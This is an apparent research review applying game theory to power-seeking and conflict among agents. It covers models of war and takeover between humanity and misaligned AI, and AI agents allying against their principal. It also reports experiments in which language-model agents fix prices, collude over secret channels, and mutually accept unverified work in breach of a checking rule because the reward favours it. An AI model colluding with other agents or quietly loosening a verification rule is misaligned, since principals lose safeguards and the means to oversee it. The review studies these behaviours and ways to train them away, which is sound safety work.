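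## Power among several agents: fear, conflict and coalitions

Other agents can give an agent an additional reason to seek power. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, manage neighbouring parts of a computer network for different firms. Each can either restrain itself or arm, meaning it acquires access that would let it shut the other out. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
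| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents like mutual restraint best. If A is sure that B will restrain, arming lowers A's payoff from 4 to 3. If A is sure that B will arm, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by restraining. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Let q be the probability that A assigns to B arming.

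1. Restraining is worth 4(1 − q) on average.
2. Arming is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q.
3. Arming is better if 3 − q > 4 − 4q, which means q > 1/3.

So A may arm even if it thinks B will probably choose restraint. If A has no idea what B will do, and so gives each choice a probability of one half, its expected payoff is 2.5 from arming and 2 from restraint.

### Fear that feeds on itself

Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with nuclear war in mind. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other fears being shot and will shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

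A few aggressive agents can set off such fear in a large population. Suppose agents meet at random and differ only in how much they value mutual restraint. Each knows how common the types are but not which type it is facing. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Share of agents | Value of mutual restraint | Chance of meeting an armed agent above which this type arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | Always arms |
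| 15% | 3.2 | 9% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 20% |
| 55% | 4 | 33% |

The agents that always arm make up 10 per cent of the population, which is enough to make those with a threshold of 9 per cent arm too. This brings the armed share to 25 per cent, so the agents with a threshold of 20 per cent also arm. The share is then 45 per cent, and the rest arm as well. Everyone ends up armed, although 90 per cent of the agents like mutual restraint best. If the agents in the second row valued restraint at 4, as the majority do, all but the aggressive 10 per cent could remain unarmed.

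The arming game shows that an agent can seek power without a built-in wish for it. The payoffs don't reward being armed for its own sake, since arming against a restrained neighbour lowers an agent's payoff by 1. The result depends on the payoff for being unarmed against an armed neighbour, which is 0. If it were 1, an agent would arm only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to arm. If it were 2, an agent would never gain by arming. Better protection for unarmed agents can therefore remove the motive to arm without changing anyone's goals.

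### When attacking pays

Conflict can have motives other than fear. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model a game between humanity and a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with ours. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Humans could attack by switching the system off or retraining it to have different goals. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0.

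This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, with every payoff multiplied by 1,000, so even complete trust would not prevent conflict. The result depends on the assumptions that humanity acts as a single player, that the two sides move once and simultaneously, and that an attack on a passive opponent is decisive. The AI system must also be strong enough to threaten humanity but not so strong that humans can't threaten it.

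Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then trade over a long period, and either side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked.

Suppose trade adds the same amount to each side's payoff from peace. Attacking a peaceful opponent stops being worthwhile once that amount exceeds 2,000. If trade adds 3,000, each side gets 6,000 from peace, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as in the arming game. Each side would still attack out of fear if it put the chance of being attacked above one half.

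Both sides also have to gain enough from trade. If trade adds 3,000 for humans but only 1,000 for the AI system, the system still gets more by attacking. Humans can foresee this, so they attack too, even though they would prefer peace if the system were peaceful. Legal rights alone don't solve this, because courts couldn't deter a system that could disempower humanity. Peace depends on both sides expecting the trade to continue and to be worth more than a successful attack.

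### Why a bargain can fail

Wars are costly, so two sides with opposed goals can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model of this idea, the bargaining model of war, to ask when humans and AI systems would fail to reach one.

Two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, minus a share d that the fighting destroys. A side that wins with probability p expects p(1 − d) from fighting. With an even chance of victory and 20 per cent destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

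This argument assumes that the two sides agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot and each side believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Each then demands at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the pot, so their demands add up to more than the whole. With this much destroyed, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125 per cent. If war destroyed half the pot, they could settle even if both were certain of victory.

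Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about their chances of victory more than human enemies usually do. Benchmark scores don't translate into those chances, and there would be no earlier war between humans and AI systems to use as a guide. Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a settlement, since both sides could be equally uncertain. But they may analyse the evidence differently or bluff, and Goldstein thinks many people would assume that AI systems could never be a serious opponent.

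A settlement can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, if one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 10 per cent chance later. The two sides have one pot to divide now, and later pots are worth three times as much in total. War destroys 20 per cent of every pot, now and later, and the winner keeps the rest.

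1. War now gives humans 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6 on average.
2. If humans wait, the AI system can later hold them to what they would expect from a war then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.24.
3. Even if the system gave humans the whole of the present pot, peace would be worth only 1.24 to them, so they do better by attacking now.

Both sides would prefer to share everything equally, which would give each of them 2. But once the system was stronger, it would have no reason to keep a promise to share. Peace would be possible if the shift in power were smaller. If the humans' later chance were 30 per cent, for example, waiting could be worth up to 1.72 to them. Goldstein likewise worries most about sudden jumps in ability, and cites an argument that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually.

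Some disputes are about power itself. Accepting an off switch weakens an AI system in every later dispute, and letting the system improve itself likewise weakens humans. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities to prevent power shifts, but by his own reasoning a cap would be hard to agree on with a system that was already strong. A cap is more promising if humans impose it before any system can resist.

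If war breaks out, each side must decide whether to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. This has the same structure as the arming game, except that a side chooses total war once it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Drawing on Schelling, Goldstein argues that human enemies often rely on focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognise without discussing them. They may stop at a coastline or spare civilians. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory to be spared in return. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory or a place in democratic institutions, partly so that they have more in common with humans.

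His analysis assumes that both sides act rationally and have roughly comparable power. If an AI system were vastly stronger, it would lose little in a war and have little reason to bargain.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In the bargaining model, both sides can gain from a settlement because war destroys something. In a two-player constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so no settlement can make both players better off. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) examines power in constant-sum games.

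They extended the measure of power as average success to games with several players by holding the other players' strategies fixed. A player's power is the best result it could get against those strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' powers add up to at least the constant total, and to exactly that total only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

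The players' powers add up to at least the constant, because the best result each player could get is at least as good as the one it actually gets, and the actual results add up to the constant. The powers add up to exactly the constant only if no player could do better by changing its strategy, as in a Nash equilibrium.

In a simple example, two players, A and B, each show one side of a coin. A gets 1 if the sides match, B gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

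| Strategies | A's power | B's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A always shows heads, B chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When a player improves, opponents have fewer mistakes to exploit and can lose power. In matching pennies, A wins if the two coins match and B wins if they differ. If both always show heads, A wins, but B could win by switching to tails, so both have the power to win. If B starts choosing at random, A can no longer predict B's choice, and A's power falls.

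Stavrianos and Turner suggest that as agents become more capable, power becomes scarcer and one agent gains it only at another's expense. A commenter on their article thought the theorem was nearly obvious. Turner replied that he had first expected the players' powers always to add up to the constant, and was surprised that their sum could exceed it. The theorem is about how much power the players have, so it doesn't show that they will try to get more. It also covers only the extreme case of completely opposed interests. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, places games in which all players receive the same payoff at the opposite extreme.

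In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) simulated two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI system. The researchers gave them many pairs of randomly chosen, independent goals. For each pair, the human agent first learned the best way to move as if the AI agent did not yet exist. It then stopped learning, and the AI agent learned the best reply to its behaviour. The researchers measured how much power each combination of positions gave each agent, and calculated the correlation between the two agents' power.

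The correlation was negative in all four settings, so positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Stopping the agents from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had fewer options when they were next to each other and so both benefited from keeping apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, with the AI agent having the most power when it was positioned to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9, though they didn't publish the data.

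Trapping the human agent was useful to the AI agent even though their goals were unrelated. But the simulation builds in some of the conflict by making each agent's reward depend on both agents' positions. If each cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither would have reason to care where the other went. The human agent is also easy to exploit because it never adapts to the AI agent.

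Power can become concentrated even when all agents want the same thing. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents trained only to do well at a shared task can come to depend heavily on one agent. If that agent fails or turns hostile, all of them do worse. Li and Dennis argue for training methods that explicitly limit this concentration of power.

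Another proposal, from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), is to give an AI system an objective based on people's combined long-term power. The paper cautiously argues that this might be safer than having the system maximise utility directly. If people's interests conflict, however, giving one person more power can take power from another, so the effects of the objective depend heavily on how it combines different people's power.

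### A superintelligence that leaves something behind

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from a much less equal conflict. A superintelligent system places no value on human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc. If humans can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the system buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes the system is too strong to punish and asks whether it would take everything.

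If humans can move to a rival system's territory, many producers will leave a system that steals everything. That system will then have less to take later, so it may prefer to take only part of their output. Even if humans cannot leave, the system has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything have little incentive to produce more.

Let S be what the system gets by taking everything once, T what it gets per round by taking only part, and s what it gets per round after taking everything. It prefers to take only part if its discount factor is at least (S − T)/(S − s). If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. The same formula applies to sellers who keep prices high because they value future profits. The trapped humans correspond to the customers, who are exploited but not ruined.

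In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. Humans know that it would steal any surplus, so they produce just enough to live on. A patient system can then do better by paying for zinc in advance. If the zinc is worth 10 to the system and ignoring humans is worth 8, the system buys the zinc as long as it values later delivery at 80 per cent or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise, it leaves humans at subsistence level.

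Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only when humans can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system cares little about the future. He therefore warns that designing AI systems to be short-sighted, which some researchers recommend to reduce power-seeking, could encourage a powerful system to plunder.

But patience protects people only if the system would get less after ruining them than by taxing them. Suppose it could use their land and energy to run machines that produced 7 per round. Ruining people would then give it 10 at once and 7 in every later round, compared with 6 per round from taxing them, so no amount of patience would make it hold back. Thompson answers that even a system better than people at everything could gain by leaving simple work to them and using its computing power for harder problems. That is a good reason for the system to delegate simple work,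 but it doesn't favor people over cheap machines that need the same resources.

The payoffs also change between his games. When the system can tax people repeatedly, taking what little they produce after a theft is worth more to it than trade. When it has a single opportunity, taking what people produce for subsistence is worth less than trade. This assumption may be reasonable if people at subsistence level have almost nothing, but it is the only reason the system pays in advance instead of robbing them.

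Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) contains a model in which an AI system takes everything. The system is stronger than each human, always benefits from more resources, and can seize them without any loss to itself. It doesn't need to be stronger than all humans together, because the model rules out coalitions.

### Two agents and a principal

Coalitions matter once there are three players. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, and their principal have to divide one unit of a resource, such as control over a firm's computers. Any two of them can together take the whole unit and leave the third with nothing. This is the three-player majority game, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed in the 1940s.

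No division of the unit is stable. In any division, at least one player gets a positive amount x, so the other two together get 1 − x. Those two can both gain by joining forces, taking the whole unit and sharing the extra x between them.

For example, suppose A and B take half each and the principal gets nothing. The principal can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both. B now has nothing and can offer the principal 0.5, keeping the other 0.5. A is then left out and can make an offer to B or the principal, and the bargaining can continue without end.

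The two AI agents ally with each other in some of these divisions, and one of them allies with the principal in others. The payoffs alone therefore don't determine which coalition forms. To predict that, we would also need to know who can make offers first, who trusts whom, and which promises the players can enforce.

An alliance between the agents counts as collusion under the definitions based on gains and losses, provided that the baseline gives the principal a share and gives each agent less than the alliance does. The alliance also gives both agents power over the resource that neither could have taken alone. Neither agent needs to care about the other or share its goals. Because the total is fixed, the principal loses whatever the agents gain.

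### Would misaligned systems check each other?

In the majority game, agents with opposed goals can side together, contrary to the strong version of the claim that misaligned systems would check each other. People who hope for such checks point out that these systems may distrust one another as much as they oppose us. Distrust gives an agent a reason to betray another agent, but the agent may also have a reason to betray its principal.

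The weaker claim, that they would often check each other, depends on how well different pairs can cooperate. Suppose some pairs can take less than the whole unit, perhaps because they can't fully rely on each other's promises. In a stable division, each pair must receive at least as much as its members could take together. Adding up what the three pairs receive counts every player's share twice, so the total is 2. A stable division is therefore possible only if the amounts the three pairs could take add up to no more than 2. This condition is also sufficient if no pair can take more than 1 and no player can take anything alone.

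| What each pair can take | Total | Stable division |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair: 1 | 3 | None |
| The two agents: 1; the principal with either agent: 0.5 | 2 | Half to each agent, nothing to the principal |
| The principal with either agent: 1; the two agents: 0 | 2 | Everything to the principal |
| Every pair: 0.6 | 1.8 | Several, including a third to each |

The second row shows the danger Yudkowsky has in mind when he argues that superintelligent systems could make agreements that people can't join. If the agents can verify each other's promises, for instance by reading each other's code, but the principal can't verify theirs, the agents' alliance may be the only stable one.

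In the third row, the agents can take nothing without the principal's consent, so they have to compete for that consent. With only one agent, the principal might have to share. Rivalry between agents thus strengthens a principal who already has a veto, such as an off switch that the agents can't disable even by working together. If the agents can take even a small amount without the principal, the total exceeds 2 and the arrangement is no longer stable.

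The last row suggests the more modest aim of limiting how much any two players can seize. If no pair can take more than two-thirds of the unit, equal shares are stable, and the principal doesn't have to predict which players will trust each other.

Thompson's rival superintelligent systems compete for human producers, which limits how much each can take, but he recognises that people lose this protection if the systems collude. Two rivals could agree to refuse each other's refugees and then tax their own populations more heavily. Like sellers in a price-fixing cartel, each would have to value future gains enough not to lure away the other's producers. The patience that keeps a single predator from taking everything could therefore help several predators maintain a cartel.

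## Language-model agents placed in these games

Payoffs alone don't always determine which equilibrium players will reach, so researchers have put language models into games like these to see how the models play.

### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 run both sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues. They compared two sets of instructions, testing each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one repeated how important profit was, while the other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

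Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but the prompt that only stressed profit led to much higher prices and to total profits close to what a single owner would earn. Weaker knowledge of the market does not explain the difference, because the agents given this prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers restarted the runs from an early round, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Agents with the new notes charged substantially more. The sellers' prices also followed a pattern of reward and punishment. When one seller cut its price, the other tended to charge less for several rounds, though the reduction shrank over time. The main results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

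All this fits the theory in which fear of retaliation sustains collusion. But the theory could not have predicted the effect of the prompts, because the payoffs were the same under both.

### Four sellers from four companies

In most pricing experiments, all sellers use the same algorithm, which real competitors may not do. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the market to four sellers and mixed models from four companies. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, the cheapest on offer, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. Lee tested 11 combinations in 20 runs each, with 200 rounds per run and no communication between sellers. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four sellers would have charged 2.05.

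Four sellers can sustain the single owner's price in this market if their discount factor is at least about 0.56, according to the formula for products that differ. The prompt asked for the highest total long-run profit, so the theory allows full collusion equally for all four models, but they behaved very differently. The table gives the collusion index, or profit gain, for eight of the combinations.

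| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

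The GPT sellers had a negative index because they charged too much, not because they competed. In most of their runs, prices drifted so far above the single owner's price that many customers bought nothing. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep nearly every market from settling.

Once prices had settled, the sellers rarely retaliated when a rival undercut them. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to an undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Some undercuts were as small as one cent, so larger ones might have provoked a stronger reaction. Still, the threat of retaliation probably did not keep these prices high.

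Lee's simpler explanation is that markets that opened with high prices tended to end with high prices, because prices fell for about the first 30 rounds and then largely stopped moving. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices froze at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. These sellers were more like Asker and colleagues' programs, which got stuck at a high price because they stopped trying others, than like a cartel that punishes price cuts.

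The mixed markets are a small test of Drexler's view that diversity makes collusion harder. Their average index was 31 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for single-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. But Gemini and Claude had a higher index together than either had alone, so using different models does not guarantee competition. None of the effects of mixing just two models is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

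The theory of price leadership, an older economic model, predicted how the sellers would share the profits. In this theory, a firm that keeps its price high loses customers to followers that charge slightly less. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. On the collusion index, DeepSeek's profits came to 87 per cent and Gemini's to 59 per cent. A regulator that looked for the seller with the largest gain would therefore find a follower rather than the seller that had kept the price high.

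### A written ban and a real penalty

In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied such a market with two sellers and several goods. In earlier experiments with it, language-model sellers had divided the market, each withdrawing from the good the other could make more cheaply.

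The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs each, using three pairs of identical models and three pairs of models from different companies. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In the third condition, a separate system looked for signs of coordination in the market results and imposed penalties it had announced in advance. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

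We would expect this from the repeated game, because a ban that nobody enforces leaves the payoffs unchanged, whereas a penalty makes collusion less profitable. Wording can still matter, since Fish and colleagues changed prices considerably with a few sentences about strategy. Lee reports that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs, so diversity gave little protection here either.

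### When agents can talk privately

The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an experiment in which sellers in an auction could message each other through a chat channel, unlike the sellers above. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then read the records and rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36 per cent. In one game, a Grok 4 seller drew up a rota, told the other sellers what prices to ask, and had one of them sit out when that seller couldn't make a profit.

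The scores reflect one model's opinion of the records and don't measure how much buyers lost. That model was also one of those being tested, with a share of 51 per cent. But the direction of the result is unsurprising, because talking helps players agree on one of a repeated game's many equilibria, even though it doesn't change the payoffs. Sellers who see only prices must find an equilibrium by trial and error.

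Nakamura and colleagues gave a secret channel to some of the agents in a team that was supposed to cooperate. Most of the models they tested tended to collude at the team's expense, without any special training. They judged collusion by what agents did, because agents sometimes discuss a collusive plan without carrying it out. The three-player majority game allows such coalitions but doesn't predict how often they will form. Zeng and Rudzicz studied competing agents that could choose to collude using secret tools. These experiments show whether agents will use a means of colluding that they are given, but they are weaker evidence that agents would create one themselves.

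### Checking work under an impossible rule

Agents that check each other's work can collude without a secret channel, as Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed with a game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two later studies use the same game. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game and reanalyses its published records.

Two agents go through ten episodes together and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as checking a piece of code for errors. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete work log, and must otherwise reject. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the messages in an episode can carry only about 1,000. The agents therefore never receive a complete log and must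 reject every time.

The reward creates the opposite incentive. An agent gets 10 points if it correctly judges whether its partner's work was right, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work is correct. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo, Fu and colleagues studied most closely, did its tasks correctly about 87 per cent of the time. If both agents are that reliable, their average points per episode are as follows, with A's points first.

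| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4, 17.4 | 10, 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10, 10 | 2.6, 2.6 |

Accepting earns an agent 7.4 more points whatever its partner does. If only points count, mutual acceptance is therefore the only equilibrium. Unlike sellers in a cartel, the agents have no incentive to betray each other, so mutual acceptance does not depend on threats or trust.

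Shi, Zhang and Yang count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. This happened at least once in 93.6 per cent of their sequences, across ten models. In some of these sequences the agents openly agreed to relax the rule, and in the rest one agent first relaxed it privately.

The notes that agents wrote to themselves after each episode clearly showed the private route. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 64 per cent of the time after writing such a note, compared with 11 per cent after other notes.

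The payoff table predicts the agents' final behaviour, but not how they reach it. An agent that cared only about points and knew how reliable its partner was would accept from the start, but the language models followed the rule at first and stopped only after several episodes in which the feedback marked their rejections as wrong. The table also does not explain the differences between models. On ten of the sequences, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 per cent of episodes and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 per cent, although both did most of their tasks correctly (86 and 91.5 per cent respectively).

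The reward seems to trigger the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) ran 45 pairs of agents for ten episodes each without any reward, and none of the episodes were collusive. These pairs also received no feedback on their verdicts, so we can't tell whether the reward or the feedback mattered more.

The more accurate agents are, the harder it is to get them to check each other's work by penalising them for accepting faulty work. Luo, Fu and colleagues calculate how large the penalty would have to be if a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. With a partner that is right 87 per cent of the time, the extra penalty would have to exceed 11 points. By the same formula, the threshold rises to 36 points for a partner that is right 95 per cent of the time.

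### Collusion or common sense?

The agents may have reacted sensibly to a bad rule. Rejecting everything would mean turning down a lot of good work, and a person in the same position might well settle for a summary. Cahyono accepts much of this, calling the agents' first acceptances a reasonable adaptation.

There are also reasons to blame the agents. They were instructed to maximise reward while complying with the rule, so the rule came first. They could always comply by rejecting, and they had room to explain that the log was too long to send. Their leniency also did some damage, since the untrained Qwen model approved faulty work in about one in ten of its verdicts.

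Both agents earn more than they would if both rejected, and the principal loses a safeguard. This is weak collusion if we count that loss as harm, but it isn't strong collusion, because mutual rejection is not an equilibrium under this reward.

Cahyono also explored whether the agents were protecting each other, in a small pilot with one model, GPT-6-Luna. An auditor asked agents whether they had received the full log, and a truthful "no" would take 10 points from the partner. The colluding agents never lied in 60 answers. They also accepted only two of 27 pieces of wrong work when the partner had admitted that it might be wrong. In Cahyono's main experiment, only nine of the 45 colluding pairs had started with an open agreement. Those nine fit the ordinary meaning of "collusion" well, but most of the others look more like two agents that had picked up the same bad habit.

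### When the reward stops

Agents can keep up the habit after its cause is removed. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted without the log in two episodes, saved their complete history, and then continued it in several ways, changing one thing each time. The experiment used three models, with 15 histories for each, and a shorter version of the game with two rounds of messages per episode. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes.

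| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message from an auditor | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
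| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the runs where agents knew the reward had stopped, they read a notice about it at the start of every episode. In the runs with a replaced agent or wiped memories, the reward stopped without notice. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," even though the protocol required it to reject.

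Without the reward, both verdicts earn nothing, so a payoff-based model doesn't predict which one an agent that cares only about points will choose. The penalty is a better test. If a partner's work is right with probability p, accepting now earns 10p − 10 points on average and rejecting earns 10 − 10p. Accepting can't do better than rejecting even with a perfect partner, yet two of the models almost always went on accepting. They clearly weren't choosing the verdict with the higher payoff in each episode, though they might have adapted eventually, since the agents had only four episodes to notice the change and the auditor's message did help.

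Replacing one agent consistently ended collusion only when the reward was also switched off. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, though the agent that stayed still accepted it in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward still running, most pairs soon colluded again. For GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with two of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and four of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

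Cahyono contrasts this with Q-learning sellers, which stop colluding when they meet a new rival because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. The contrast holds for the individual agent, since a language model's assessment that a summary is good enough doesn't depend on who sent it. It is weaker for the pair, because the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, which also lost most of their extra profit with a new partner, then recovered much faster than they had first learned.

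The belief is stored in the agent's memory, and part of that memory was often enough to sustain collusion. Without the record of past messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, Gemini colluded about half as often, and DeepSeek kept colluding as before. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents could remember only their last five episodes. Their collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and it had ended by the fifth episode.

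Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, then gave them faulty work to check. The colluding agents accepted it in only two of 135 cases. This shows that they would use a log when they had one, but not that they would insist on one. In runs by Luo, Fu and colleagues, messages were long enough for the complete log from the start, but Qwen3.6 still accepted work without it in 35 per cent of its verdicts, even by a check that ignored formatting differences.

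The rates may also not hold for other pairs or tasks. Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. In another pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents searched a database instead of checking code, and their collusion fell to one of 25 episodes after they were told that the reward had stopped.

### Training agents to insist on evidence

Wiping an agent's memory also removes whatever else it has learned, so Luo, Fu and colleagues tried to change the model itself. They trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depended on whether the log had arrived:

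- If the complete log arrived, a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point.
- If it didn't, rejecting earned nothing and accepting cost 1 point, even if the partner's work was right.

The researchers used these rewards only to adjust the model's parameters. In the game, the agents saw the same points and feedback as before, which still favoured accepting. The researchers also rewarded each agent for doing its own task correctly. A comparison version trained without this reward became worse at its work.

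After training on 192 interactions of six episodes each, the model played ten new sequences of ten episodes. Collusion fell from 65 to 1 per cent of episodes, while the share of tasks done correctly barely changed, from 87 to 86.5 per cent. The effect persisted when the rule was reworded, when the message limit changed, and when the trained agent had an untrained partner. With that partner, the trained agent accepted unverified work in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, but the partner still accepted such work as often as before.

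These agents keep rejecting even though accepting would earn them more points, so the points in the game don't predict what they do. The training rewards predict it much better, because under those rewards rejecting is always the better choice when the log is missing. The trained agents still noticed that the feedback marked their rejections as wrong, and about a third of the time they wrote a note loosening the rule. But they acted on such a note in the next episode only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent before training.

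The method needs a rule that a program can check, such as whether a log arrived unchanged. It would be harder to apply where assessing the evidence takes judgement, as it often does when one agent reviews another's work. Luo, Fu and colleagues tested it in only one game, with two agents at a time. Even when the messages were long enough to hold the complete log, the trained model accepted work without it in 21 per cent of its verdicts, according to the check that ignored formatting.

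## Which assumptions fail when behaviour is learned

Luo, Fu and colleagues retrained an AI model and cut collusion from 65 to 1 per cent of episodes without changing the game. A payoff table gives the same prediction for the AI before and after retraining, so it must be wrong about at least one version. Most minimal game-theoretic models make similar assumptions about their players, and training can break each one. A broken assumption can make the game-theoretic model overstate or understate collusion or power-seeking.

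### The agent maximises the stated payoff

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

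This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in an unfamiliar situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The rewards in CoinRun were all correct, but during training going right earned the same rewards as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much better at finding it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level. A method in *CoinRun* (2023) learned the right goal without rewards in the new levels, although the agent had to practise in them. All these remedies depend on knowing what will change after training, which is easier to predict in a video game than in office work.

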